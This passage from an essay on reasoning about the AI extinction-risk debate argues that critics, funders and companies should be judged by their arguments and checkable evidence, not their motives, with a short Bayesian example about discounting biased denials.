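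That last conclusion is close to the one Gebru and Torres want, and Thorstad reaches it without mentioning eugenics. He also co-edited the collection *Essays on Longtermism* with Hilary Greaves, who set out strong longtermism with MacAskill. Judging him by his associations would therefore give no clear answer about whether to trust him, but readers can check for themselves whether Dreamland works.

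### The same rule for critics and companies

People who fear extinction also attribute their opponents' views to faulty thinking or motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and hope to reveal the sceptics' motivations. C. S. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism", in which a person assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how the error arose. But Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also answer many of the arguments directly, and they concede at one point that they can't in good faith say whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

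Torres handled an opponent's interests better in one respect in an early dispute over longtermism. In the reply *A Harmful Idea*, Torres wrote that Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, was "defending her boss' views", then reproduced her whole article and answered it point by point. Balwit's employer was relevant to how far readers should trust her word, and Torres could mention it without committing the genetic fallacy because Torres answered her arguments separately.

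The foundations that fund work on present harms have interests too, so when a researcher they fund calls extinction a fantasy, the claim deserves the same discount as a warning from a Coefficient-funded researcher. DAIR's scepticism about superintelligence isn't strong evidence if its donors would only have supported a sceptic. But nobody needs to trust DAIR to learn what data workers earn, because a journalist can check the workers' payslips.

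Companies that sell AI have a much larger financial interest, and they may exaggerate the danger to make a product seem powerful or deny it to avoid regulation. In the worked example, an independent expert's denial would cut the reader's belief in the risk from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If a company would deny the risk with probability 0.9 whether or not it was real, its denial should leave her belief at 10 per cent. Discounting a biased denial therefore leaves her with a higher estimate than trusting it would.

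LeCun worked for Meta during most of the years when he was dismissing the risk of extinction, and Hinton had left Google by the time he gave his public warnings. Hinton's word therefore deserves somewhat more weight than LeCun's, but this is no reason to think LeCun's arguments are wrong. Similarly, a company's assurance that its latest model is safe deserves little weight, but a test result that outsiders can reproduce deserves as much weight from the company as from anyone else.
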